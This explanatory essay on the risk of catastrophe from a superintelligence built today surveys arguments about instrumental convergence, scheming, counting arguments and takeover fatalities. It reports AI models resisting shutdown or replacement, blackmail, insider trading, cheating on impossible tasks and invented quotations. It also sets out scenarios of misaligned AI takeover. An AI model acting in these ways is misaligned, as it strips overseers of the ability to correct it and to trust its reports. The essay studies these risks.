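# The risk of catastrophe if superintelligence were built today, and how alignment work lowers it

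## What the question asks

One way to quantify the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is to ask how likely a superintelligence would be to cause an existential catastrophe if it were created today. The answer depends on when the question is asked. People who reason this way usually start with a probability near certainty for a world in which nobody has worked on making such a system safe, and they lower it as that work accumulates. Someone who knows roughly how high the risk is now, and how fast it falls, can compare what the world would gain by waiting another year with what it would lose.

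A superintelligence, or ASI, is an AI much more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Nobody has built one. Most writers on the subject expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as humans across a wide variety of tasks, to come first. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, though some authors define it differently. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), counts a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to about zero. Other authors count only extinction, or count any irreversible loss of human control over AI. Estimates of the risk can therefore differ considerably just because their definitions differ.

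"Risk" here means the probability of an unwanted event, not its probability multiplied by its severity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this use of "risk" to mean probability is the oldest of the word's quantitative senses.

Alignment means making an AI's aims and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity, intend. A misaligned AI pursues something else. Burden and colleagues (2023) define an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The choice of entity affects the calculations below. Alignment work is the research and engineering, done up to a given date, that makes an aligned superintelligence more likely.

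### A hypothetical with a date

The question is hypothetical because it combines capabilities that nobody has yet with the alignment knowledge of the stated date. Steven Adler asks nearly the same question in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He asks what would happen if somebody built superintelligence with methods like those used in AI development today. The book's argument is also conditional, and it doesn't apply if AI progress stalls before superintelligence.

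In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) put the risk of catastrophe if superintelligence were built in August 2022 at a very uncertain 50%, then asked how fast further alignment work would lower it. Binder had already tied the risk to a launch date in 2021, with a small model that compared the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence with the background risk of going without one. In a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes the probability of catastrophe as a function of the launch date and works out how long people alive today should want to wait.

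The starting risk, p0, is the probability of existential catastrophe if somebody built superintelligence today. The risk at launch, P(t), is the same probability for a superintelligence built t years from now, so P(0) = p0. The no-work risk is the probability for a superintelligence built without any alignment work. Some alignment work already exists, so p0 should be lower than the no-work risk, though how much lower is open to dispute. The rate of safety progress, g, is the fraction by which P(t) falls each year. Formulas in continuous time use the equivalent rate r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10% a year (g = 0.10) corresponds to r of about 0.105.

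"Today" in p0 always means the day of the estimate. McAleese made his estimate more than four years ago, so it applies to 2026 only if we assume that alignment research has achieved nothing since.

The word "created" is also ambiguous, and authors seldom say which meaning they intend. A company that had a superintelligence today could release it at once or study it for some months first. Bostrom expects the difference to be large. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker precursors and guess which techniques will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can run it in a constrained environment, probe how it fails, and use its abilities for safety work, so he expects a burst of rapid progress. Someone who assumes those months of study is counting knowledge that nobody has on the stated date, and will give a lower risk estimate than someone who assumes immediate release.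 Immediate release fits the phrase "if it were created today" better. Bostrom also grants that there may never be a single moment of launch, only a long run of incremental advances and deployments. He assumes a single moment because it makes the trade-offs easier to see, and he expects them to carry over to messier cases.

### Figures that answer a different question

People most often confuse this question with the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 10%. As McAleese explains, such a figure depends on the chance that somebody creates superintelligence this century and the chance of a catastrophe afterwards. It therefore allows for the possibility that nobody ever builds one. Ord's figure also takes decades of preparation into account, because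 he assumed that humanity would put significant effort into reducing the risk.

The two figures can be far apart. If, for example, there is an 80% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2100, and work done before launch lowers the risk at launch to 12.5%, the risk by 2100 is 0.80 × 0.125, or 10%. Someone who accepts those numbers can consistently believe that a superintelligence built this year would carry a 60% risk. A figure that is conditional on superintelligence but has no date attached is also hard to interpret, because the person giving it has assumed a launch date and an amount of preparation without stating them.

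The risk from AI models now in use is a separate question. McAleese judged in 2022 that systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, were not a major source of existential risk because they lacked the general understanding needed to, for example, carry out complex long-term plans or invent powerful new technologies. Models have improved enormously since, and Adler notes that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had recently classified some of their systems at new levels of risk. But he adds that these were still not superintelligence, and that Yudkowsky and Soares were not describing the dangers of existing systems. Someone can think today's models are fairly safe and still expect disaster from a superintelligence built with the same methods. The behavior of today's models is relevant as evidence about whether those methods produce the aims developers want.

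People also confuse the risk of building a superintelligence with the risk from one already assumed to be misaligned. Experts disagree even about the second risk. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have reason to kill everyone, would be able to, and so would do it. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that everyone would die if somebody deployed a misaligned superintelligence. They differ partly because of what they count, since Bostrom's figure concerns extinction. Takeover risk is the probability that misaligned AI systems seize control from humans, whether or not everyone dies. A takeover with survivors would still be an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroyed most of humanity's potential.

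### Splitting the probability

The relation between these quantities is easiest to see when one divides the outcomes by whether the superintelligence is aligned:

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{built}) = P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{built}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{misaligned}) + P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{built}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{aligned})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", and every term refers to a system built on the stated date. The probabilities that the system is misaligned and that it is aligned add up to one. Alignment comes in degrees, so the calculation needs a threshold for how far an AI's aims may stray before it counts as misaligned. A stricter threshold moves probability from the aligned branch of the sum to the misaligned branch and changes the other factors to match, but the total stays the same.

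The numbers in this table are invented and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| Case | Chance of misalignment | Catastrophe if misaligned | Catastrophe if aligned | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 70% | 80% | 5% | 57.5% |
| Alignment work halves the chance of misalignment | 35% | 80% | 5% | 31.25% |
| Better defences against a hostile AI | 70% | 60% | 5% | 43.5% |
| Fewer ways for an aligned AI to lead to disaster | 70% | 80% | 2.5% | 56.75% |

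In the starting case, the misaligned branch contributes 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 to the total risk and the aligned branch contributes 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015. Nearly all of the risk comes through misalignment, and alignment work mainly acts by making misalignment less likely. Each percentage point it takes off the chance of misalignment lowers the total risk by 0.75 points, because the chance of catastrophe is 80% with misalignment and 5% without it. If misalignment led to catastrophe only 20% of the time, the same reduction would lower the total by just 0.15 points. So how much good alignment work does depends partly on the dispute between Bostrom and the two authors above over how likely misalignment is to lead to catastrophe.

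"Mainly" is needed because some work can also lower the second column of percentages. Half-successful work might do so by leaving an AI misaligned but inclined to spare people. Research on containing and monitoring a hostile system also affects that column. Bostrom separates work that improves an AI's nature from work that informs people about it, so that they can decide whether to launch. Testing can do the second kind of work. A test that leads a company to shelve a dangerous system makes the world safer, but it doesn't change the probability of catastrophe *given* a launch, which already assumes the launch happens.

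The last factor, catastrophe from an aligned superintelligence, is small in the table but not zero. One reader of the forum version of *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggested that governments whose interests conflict with the AI's would have a strong incentive to go to war against it, which would be very risky if the AI were only moderately superhuman. A reviewer of the project questioned McAleese's assumption that an aligned superintelligence would reduce the other existential risks to zero. McAleese replied that very low risk follows more or less by definition, since an aligned AI would be little danger itself and a superintelligent one should be powerful enough to deal with the other risks. This reply works well if "aligned" means aligned with humanity, but much less well if it covers obedience to one person or government, as the definition of Burden and colleagues permits.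 A superintelligence could then serve its owner faithfully and still help cause a catastrophe. Under that definition, the table's figure for this factor should be larger, and alignment work could not reduce the total risk below it.

### Step risk and state risk

Whether the date matters depends on how the risk arises. A step risk, or transition risk, is one that humanity incurs once, when it goes through a change such as the creation of superintelligence. A state risk accumulates for as long as a vulnerable condition lasts. The EA Forum wiki entry *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with some earlier mentions, and gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. Without efforts at deflection, an asteroid of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Natural risks are typically state risks, while human-made risks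 can be of either kind. McAleese classes nuclear war as a state risk because its probability also builds up year by year.

The usual tool for state risks is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). In an example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11%. It is slightly less than 12% because a catastrophe in March rules out one in June.

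Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. The chance of a fatal attack on any one day is small, but the risk accumulates over time. An operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death but, if it succeeds, adds many years of life. A patient who waits may get a better surgeon, or may die before the operation.

The same trade-off applies to superintelligence. Suppose the step risk is 40% now and a year of alignment work would reduce it to 36% (these figures are also invented). Launching today gives a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the state risk over the year is 0.5%, waiting gives 0.995 × 0.64, or about 63.7%, so the delay is worth it. If the state risk is 10%, waiting gives only 57.6%, so the delay does harm. The two options break even at a state risk of 6.25%. This calculation relies on McAleese's assumption, which his reviewer doubted, that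 a successful superintelligence ends the background danger. If some of that danger would continue after launch anyway, waiting adds less risk than the calculation implies.

Which way the comparison goes depends on how large the state risks are. In 2014 Bostrom judged them low relative to the step risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on his book, records an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect roughly 10^22 stars and have seen no sign of any civilisation that has spread among them, so there must be a step between a lifeless star and a spacefaring civilisation that almost nothing gets past. If that step lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway superintelligence, since one that colonised space would be as visible as its makers would have been. The danger would then have to come from other sources, perhaps before AI. The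 argument is ingenious but proves little. As one participant replied, an AI could destroy a civilisation without then spreading through space, and the hard step may lie in the past, for example at the origin of life.

A more serious complication is that AI itself carries both kinds of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* counts as state hazard the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, where it has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it is in use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) combines them in a single hazard rate:

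$$\lambda(t) = \left[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\,\right] e^{-S}$$

Here F is the level of capability, Ḟ is the speed at which it rises, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. The h term is the state hazard, which persists even if capability stops rising. The k term is the step hazard, which falls to zero when progress stops. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards. In the baseline calibration, development at full speed carries a 75% probability of catastrophe over the whole takeoff (the period of rapid advance towards superintelligence). The two hazards contribute equally, so either alone would give a 50% probability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same setup and assumes that the danger ends once the takeoff is complete, for example because an AI that outperforms top experts while still under human control can help align its successors.

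The 75% is a calibrated input to these models, not a measurement or a value of p0. It covers a period in which safety research continues, whereas p0 concerns a single launch with the knowledge of one day. The split between the hazards still matters to the dated question. If models short of superintelligence are dangerous just by being in use, a world that postpones superintelligence but keeps running them accumulates state risk from AI as well as from asteroids and nuclear weapons. Comparing launch dates without counting that AI risk would then make waiting look safer than it is.

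## Why the risk is put near certainty when no alignment work has been done

McAleese thinks the probability of an existential catastrophe shortly after the first superintelligence appeared could be "90% or higher" if nobody had worked on alignment beforehand. He infers this figure, rather than calculating it, from a few general arguments about how a very capable system would behave if its makers had taken no special care over its goals. Most of these arguments come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and Soares use similar arguments to conclude that catastrophe is nearly certain, even for a system built with the alignment methods of 2025.

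The arguments have four premises. The first is that intelligence does not by itself produce good goals. The second is that most goals give a capable system reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown. The third is that only a small fraction of possible goals are beneficial. The fourth is that an unaligned superintelligence takes less work to build than an aligned one, so it will tend to be built first. The second premise mostly concerns what a misaligned system would do, while the others concern how likely misalignment is.

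To put the total risk at 90%, someone has to be nearly certain both that the system would be misaligned and that misalignment would end in catastrophe. For example, a 95% chance of each gives a total of about 90% (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90). An 80% chance of each gives 64%, plus a little for the catastrophes that an aligned system might cause.

### Intelligence without good goals

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently. A chess program can get better at winning without becoming kinder, and a superintelligence could in principle be extremely good at planning but pursue a pointless goal. McAleese describes the thesis as a lack of correlation between intelligence and beneficial goals, and concludes that developers can't expect a system to have good goals just because it is intelligent.

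His conclusion needs only a weaker claim, that a very intelligent system with bad goals is possible. The claim about correlation is harder to defend, because how intelligence and goals go together in practice depends on how people make the systems. A developer who trains a model on a vast amount of human writing improves its reasoning and its grasp of human morality at the same time. But a model can grasp morality without caring about it. *The Problem* (2025), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, illustrates this with an AI that passes an ethics test without having human values. Orthogonality removes one reason for optimism, but it doesn't alone establish how probable misalignment is.

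McAleese, again drawing on Bostrom, adds that a programmer would find it much easier to give a superintelligence a meaningless goal, such as counting the digits of pi, than a complex and valuable one, such as human flourishing. This made more sense when people imagined programmers writing the goal down. Developers now adjust a network's parameters until its outputs score well, without writing a goal into it. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which is getting any particular goal into the system, and considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem. If MIRI is right, developers could not reliably install even the goal of counting the digits of pi. Simple goals would then mostly lose their advantage over complex ones, but the danger would be no lower.

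### Resources and shutdown

Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would find many of the same steps useful. In MIRI's example, an AI has the goal of moving a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. So is an engineer who wants to change the AI's goal, or anyone about to turn it off, because the ball would then stay where it is. The AI doesn't need a survival instinct to resist them; it only has to be capable and persistent. It also has a reason to collect energy, hardware and influence, since these would help with nearly any goal. McAleese describes the extreme case, in which an AI maximizes the probability of reaching its goal and covers the Earth with mines and power plants until nothing can live there.

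Even an AI with good goals has a reason to avoid being switched off. In *Why AI won't do what we want by default*, Todd points out that an AI that aims at scientific discoveries will make more of them if nobody switches it off. He also mentions signs, which he calls controversial, that current models have begun trying to avoid shutdown. In one of Anthropic's tests, its model Claude Opus 4 had access to emails saying that it would soon be replaced. Yudkowsky and Soares list blackmail and scheming by the same model among their worrying cases in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to their book.

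The argument applies only to a system that pursues some outcome over a long period and looks for ways around obstacles. MIRI replies that solving long-horizon problems is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, and that companies want AIs that can do it because they are useful. It gives the example of Stockfish, a leading chess program, which never eases off and changes its plans at once when an opponent interferes. But Stockfish also shows a limit of the argument, because it never tries to obtain a faster computer or stop its user from closing the window. The only actions it considers are moves on the board. So a system can pursue a task relentlessly without trying to influence everything that affects the task. It is much less clear that anyone could limit a superintelligence that runs companies or designs weapons in this way, since the world it reasons about would include the computers,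 the money and the people with access to the off switch.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that an AI that optimized extremely hard for long-term aims would be dangerous even if its motivations were only slightly wrong. But in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) he argues that developers don't need to build systems like that. He is least worried about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people make later ones safe, but a superintelligence built today would skip that stage.

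### Counting goals

A superintelligence could have any of an enormous number of goals, and few of them are compatible with human survival. McAleese concludes that a superintelligence with a random goal would very probably not be beneficial. This is called a counting argument, because it infers that the outcome will probably be bad from the fact that most of the possibilities are bad. The argument is hard to dispute for random goals, but developers don't draw goals at random, and people disagree about how much that changes the conclusion.

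Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), criticize a version of the argument from Carlsmith's report on scheming. A scheming AI behaves well during training because it plans to gain power later. The argument is that almost any long-term goal would give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that behaves well without scheming must have fairly specific goals. By that count, schemers outnumber non-schemers among the possible systems that score well in training, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

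Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't learn. Take a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the number of functions that get all 992 examples right, whatever they do on the rest, has about 430 million digits. The share of those functions that also gets half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to compute. Anyone who only counted functions would predict that the network fails on every new problem, yet networks trained this way do generalize. Networks that don't generalize also exist, since Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced some that were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. These usually lay close to the good networks that ordinary training finds. Training is more likely to reach some solutions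 than others, so the number of bad solutions is weak evidence of how often it ends in one.

They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is far more confident than the addition example warrants. Showing that a count is a bad guide removes a reason to expect schemers, but it doesn't give a reason to expect almost none. They do offer such reasons "very briefly", for instance that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically on a subtle cue. Their figure also covers only scheming. An AI could be misaligned without deception if it behaved well in training and then applied what it had learned badly in a situation nobody had foreseen.

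The best answer came from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, in the discussion below the essay. He would weight goals by simplicity before counting them, because training finds simple solutions more easily. This method doesn't predict that networks fail at addition, since a simple rule corresponds to many more settings of a network's parameters than a complicated one. It can still predict bad goals, because a specification that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that names helpfulness. Byrnes also points out that training corrects a wrong rule for addition because the rule produces wrong answers. A scheming AI gives the right answers whatever its goal is, so training doesn't correct the goal.

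This seems right about an AI that already understands its situation and can deceive people well. Byrnes grants that counting would provide almost no evidence about an AI that couldn't really scheme, but a superintelligence could. He also concedes that deception takes extra computation, because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and that this counts against schemers, though perhaps only very slightly.

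Another participant replied with an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of learning to get the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. Many strange rules would have fitted those episodes equally well, but the AI learned the intended one. This supports Belrose and Pope about simple systems, but the game-playing AI had no awareness that it was in training, so the experiment doesn't answer Byrnes's point about schemers.

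A more basic objection is that there may be no correct way to count. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. A "random chord" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how it is chosen, and the same is true of a "random goal".

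A commenter objected that human-friendly goals would be rare however the space of goals was defined, unless someone deliberately put a lot of specific information into it. The author replied with an analogy from biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs anyway because it selects for them. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up training that selects as dependably for AIs that don't kill people. The commenter's requirement is fair, but training on human writing does put a lot of specific information about people into the system. McAleese's argument is therefore strong for a superintelligence whose goals nobody influenced, and weaker the more the training resembles what companies actually do.

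Arguments from rarity can also apply to covertly misaligned AIs. A post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AIs under control, considers the claim that an aligned AI is in a "highly specific configuration" and will therefore tend to drift out of it. The post then suggests the same may be true of an AI that is covertly misaligned. Such an AI has to keep both its hidden goal and its good behaviour, and further training might disturb either.

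### Whether the unaligned system comes first

Building an aligned superintelligence requires solving two problems, how to make a superintelligence and how to align it, while building an unaligned one requires solving only the first. McAleese infers that the winner of a race between organizations may well be one that skipped alignment. He supports this with the example of nuclear fusion, since engineers built the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s but still cannot generate electricity from controlled fusion.

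Fission is a counterexample, since Enrico Fermi's team ran a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first atomic bomb exploded. Whether the safe or the dangerous version comes first seems to depend on the technology, and we can't infer much about AI from two conflicting examples from physics.

A greater weakness is that the two problems overlap. A company that wants to sell an AI has to make it do roughly what customers ask, so building the product includes some alignment work. A hurried company can still skip the extra work of making sure that the good behaviour persists once the system is too capable for people to check. If that extra work is large, as MIRI believes, McAleese's premise still holds for the part of alignment that matters, but the company loses little by skipping it if good behaviour mostly carries over.

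### Near certainty with today's methods

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. That figure differs from the no-work risk because it has no launch date, concerns extinction, and includes some chance that nobody builds a superintelligence. If somebody does build one with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, MIRI expects human extinction. Those methods include every alignment technique that companies now use, so Yudkowsky and Soares in effect believe that existing alignment work has hardly lowered the risk. McAleese, by contrast, lowered his estimate from 90% to 50% for 2022 because he thought this work had reduced the risk considerably.

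The first of their three main reasons is that training shapes an AI's behaviour without determining the motives behind it. In the supplement, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up caring about smooth arm movements, bright colours, approving looks from its owner, or most likely a mixture of these, all of which lead to a red barn during training. If it became much more intelligent, it could satisfy those preferences in other ways and would have no reason to keep painting barns.

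Their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to reproduce, and people ended up with preferences that are only related to reproduction. Few rushed to donate when sperm and egg banks made it possible to have hundreds of offspring. Yudkowsky and Soares once asked people online whether they would pay a dollar for a million children to be born with one of their chromosomes, the genetic equivalent of about 21,700 children. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9% said no. (They advise readers not to take the poll too seriously.)

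The comparison with evolution is imperfect. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not aim at it, whereas a language model acquires concepts of honesty and helpfulness from its training text before developers train it to be honest or helpful. Developers can also inspect and retrain a model, which makes them more like dog breeders than natural selection. These differences make it more likely that training instils something close to the intended goal, but they don't show how close it would have to be to avoid catastrophe.

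The second reason is that nobody can safely test how a superintelligence behaves when it has a real chance to take over. Without that chance, an AI may behave well whatever its goals are, just as a person who is being watched may behave well in a board game but badly in high office. Once the AI has the chance, a mistake would be fatal. This argument seems stronger than the comparison with evolution, because it doesn't depend on any theory about which goals training produces.

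Finally, the methods rely on human judgement. MIRI calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the most important alignment technique in today's systems. RLHF trains a model to produce answers that human evaluators would rate highly, so it stops working once the evaluators can't follow the model's plans. In 2023, OpenAI gave the same reason why its own alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

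*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for neither laying out their premises clearly nor offering a theory that data could refute. The first criticism is somewhat unfair to *The Problem*, which goes through the argument premise by premise. The second is fairer. MIRI cites the strange behaviour of Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft released in 2023, as a glimpse of what lies beneath a model's polished surface. If one badly behaved chatbot is evidence of alien motives, a long run of well-behaved ones should be at least weak evidence against them.

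### Alignment by default

Some researchers think alignment is already happening without any great breakthrough. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that models learn what is good and bad from their initial training on text, and that fairly light further training is enough to make them act on it. He writes that heavy optimization has mostly made models better at following their developers' intentions, though he had expected it to make them cheat constantly.

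In one of Garriga-Alonso's examples, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, put a model in the role of a stock trader under pressure, and the model traded on inside information. The rate of insider trading fell to nearly zero when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso interprets the original result as the model guessing what its boss wanted, as an employee might. He also cites Cundy and Gleave (2025), who trained a model against a lie detector that reads its internal activity and cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

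Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) attributes such results to the order of training. Developers first train a model to predict an enormous body of text (pretraining) and then train it to behave as an assistant (post-training). According to the paper, post-training works because it selects from moral dispositions the model already picked up from the text.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested part of this idea by adding synthetic documents about AI to the pretraining text. When the documents described well-behaved AIs, the model's score on measures of misalignment fell from 45% to 9%. When they described misaligned AIs, the models misbehaved noticeably more. Post-training weakened both effects without removing them. This is better evidence than anecdotes about pleasant chatbots, because the researchers changed the text themselves and measured the effect on behaviour. But it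 only partly supports the case for alignment by default, because text can evidently make a model worse as well as better, and the default therefore depends on what people happen to have written.

Readers of Garriga-Alonso's post disputed his description of the models. One cited Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when told to say if a task was impossible. Another had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document it couldn't read, and it invented some that looked just like what he wanted. Others thought this was ordinary error, not deception. Either way, the models weren't doing what the user had asked. Garriga-Alonso also claimed that nobody had seen a model scheme to take over the world, but he was relying on the models available in November 2025, which he admitted might have been too weak to try.

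The more important disagreement is about what happens as models become far more capable. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but he still regards the overall problem as unsolved. A reply on the Alignment Forum argued that a model starts from a "benign prior" and that moving it away from that prior would take more training pressure than anyone is likely to apply. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) disagrees. It argues that a model may play a decent, human-like character now but wouldn't grow into a superintelligence the way a human would, so its values would end up different, and even a modest difference could be fatal.

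The evidence shows that training on human text makes good behaviour far more common than it would be if goals were drawn at random. An estimate close to 100% that rests mainly on counting possible goals is therefore too high for any system made by current methods. But all of the evidence comes from models that people can still test and correct. For a system that nobody can correct, this evidence is consistent with a wide range of estimates, including very high ones.

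### What "no alignment work" could mean

The risk with no alignment work depends on what counts as alignment work. RLHF, which MIRI calls the most important alignment technique in use, also makes a model more useful to customers. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that companies put some effort into making their AIs helpful and friendly, or at least into avoiding embarrassment. A company with no interest in existential risk would still do that. If "no alignment work" excludes this effort, the phrase describes companies spending fortunes on systems that don't follow instructions, and probably nobody would build a superintelligence that way.

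In the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, the commenter who defended counting put the chance that a superintelligence is friendly at practically zero for a random neural network, about 20% for one that had only been pretrained, and perhaps 50% after post-training. He stressed that these were the first numbers to come into his head. The table converts them into risks by assuming that an unfriendly superintelligence always causes a catastrophe and a friendly one never does. The numbers in its last column are invented to represent the view that present training barely affects what a superintelligence would want.

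| What remains when one removes alignment work | Risk from the commenter's numbers | Risk if training barely matters |
|---|---|---|
| A capable network with random parameters | about 100% | about 100% |
| Pretraining on human text | about 80% | 98% |
| Pretraining and commercial post-training | about 50% | 95% |

The choice of definition changes the no-work risk by 50 percentage points for the commenter, but by only 5 for the person in the last column. This helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares seldom need to describe a world without alignment work. McAleese does need to, because he subtracts the effect of existing work from his 90%. His arguments about random goals fit the first row best, but only the no-work world in the last row might really have occurred. In that world, companies train their models to be useful and nobody does research on superintelligence in particular. A forecast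 for a world without the alignment community also comes closest to that row.

Even this definition leaves a question open, because people who worry about alignment have written a great deal about AIs that deceive and kill, and models train on that writing. If the results of *Alignment Pretraining* hold for much stronger systems, some of that writing makes models worse, so a world without those people would lack some harmful text as well as their techniques. Losing the techniques probably matters more, but nobody has measured the two effects together.

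### Would a takeover kill everyone?

A high probability of misalignment implies a high probability of catastrophe only if a misaligned superintelligence would take control and its control would be disastrous. MIRI is confident about both. It argues that a superintelligence would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as humans, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. It admits that such a nation would not develop technology 10,000 times as fast, because experiments take time, but expects it to defeat humanity as surely as a modern army would defeat a medieval one. This argument is most persuasive for a single system far ahead of everything else. If several AIs of similar strength existed, each might do better for a while by bargaining with people and the other AIs than by trying to take control.

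MIRI then gives three reasons why people would die. First, people need air, water, food and sunlight, which an AI could use for something else. Second, people might build a rival superintelligence, which would give an AI a motive to kill them if it could do so easily. Third, rapidly multiplying factories could heat and pollute the Earth until it became uninhabitable, perhaps within months. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also from the book's supplement, says that human extinction would be "a side effect".

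Other researchers accept much of this but doubt that everyone would die. When Soares defended his view in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the chance was "more like a 50% than a 99%". AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* argues that if everyone in a society like ours died in the same second, the AI would probably doom itself too, presumably because people still run the power stations and chip factories. This is a good argument against a sudden massacre soon after launch, but it no longer applies once machines can maintain themselves.

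The most detailed estimate is Ryan Greenblatt's, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He agrees that an AI with complete power and no motive to spare people would end up killing them all. But even a very weak motive might be enough, because sparing people would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He thinks there is an 85% chance of such a motive, which might come from the AI's training or from a trade with some other powerful party that cares about humans, such as aliens it meets later. He allows a 20% chance that a weak motive would fail anyway, for instance because competing AIs couldn't accept the delay. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a weak motive exists and suffices (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68). A stronger motive, which he thinks is 30% likely, would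 improve the odds slightly.

He then adds up three causes of death, all on the assumption that misaligned AIs have taken over:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider loss of life |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| A motive to kill people or drastically alter them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The struggle for control itself | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |

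The estimate for the struggle assumes that industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone. Together the three causes give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so on average about half of humanity dies (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51).

Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and nearly everything depends on the 85%. One reader who shared much of his reasoning put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, and the chance that it would learn to care from training at only about 1%. This reader thought that developers who had succeeded well enough to make the AI value living humans would probably have prevented the takeover as well. That is a serious objection to one of Greenblatt's sources of kindness, but it has less force for someone who thinks that training on human text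 gives models a rough concern for people, which could be too weak to prevent a takeover but strong enough to save lives afterwards.

If Greenblatt and MIRI both put the chance of a takeover at 90%, Greenblatt's figures would imply a 22.5% risk of extinction, and MIRI's reasoning would imply nearly 90%. The risk of existential catastrophe would be close to 90% in both cases as long as the takeover was permanent, because Greenblatt's survivors would have lost control of the future and might be living in shelters on a ruined planet, or as digital copies. To justify a lower estimate, one would have to argue that the AI would leave humanity a large share of its potential, and an AI willing to use only a billionth of its resources for humans would not come close to doing that.

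## Setting a figure for a particular date

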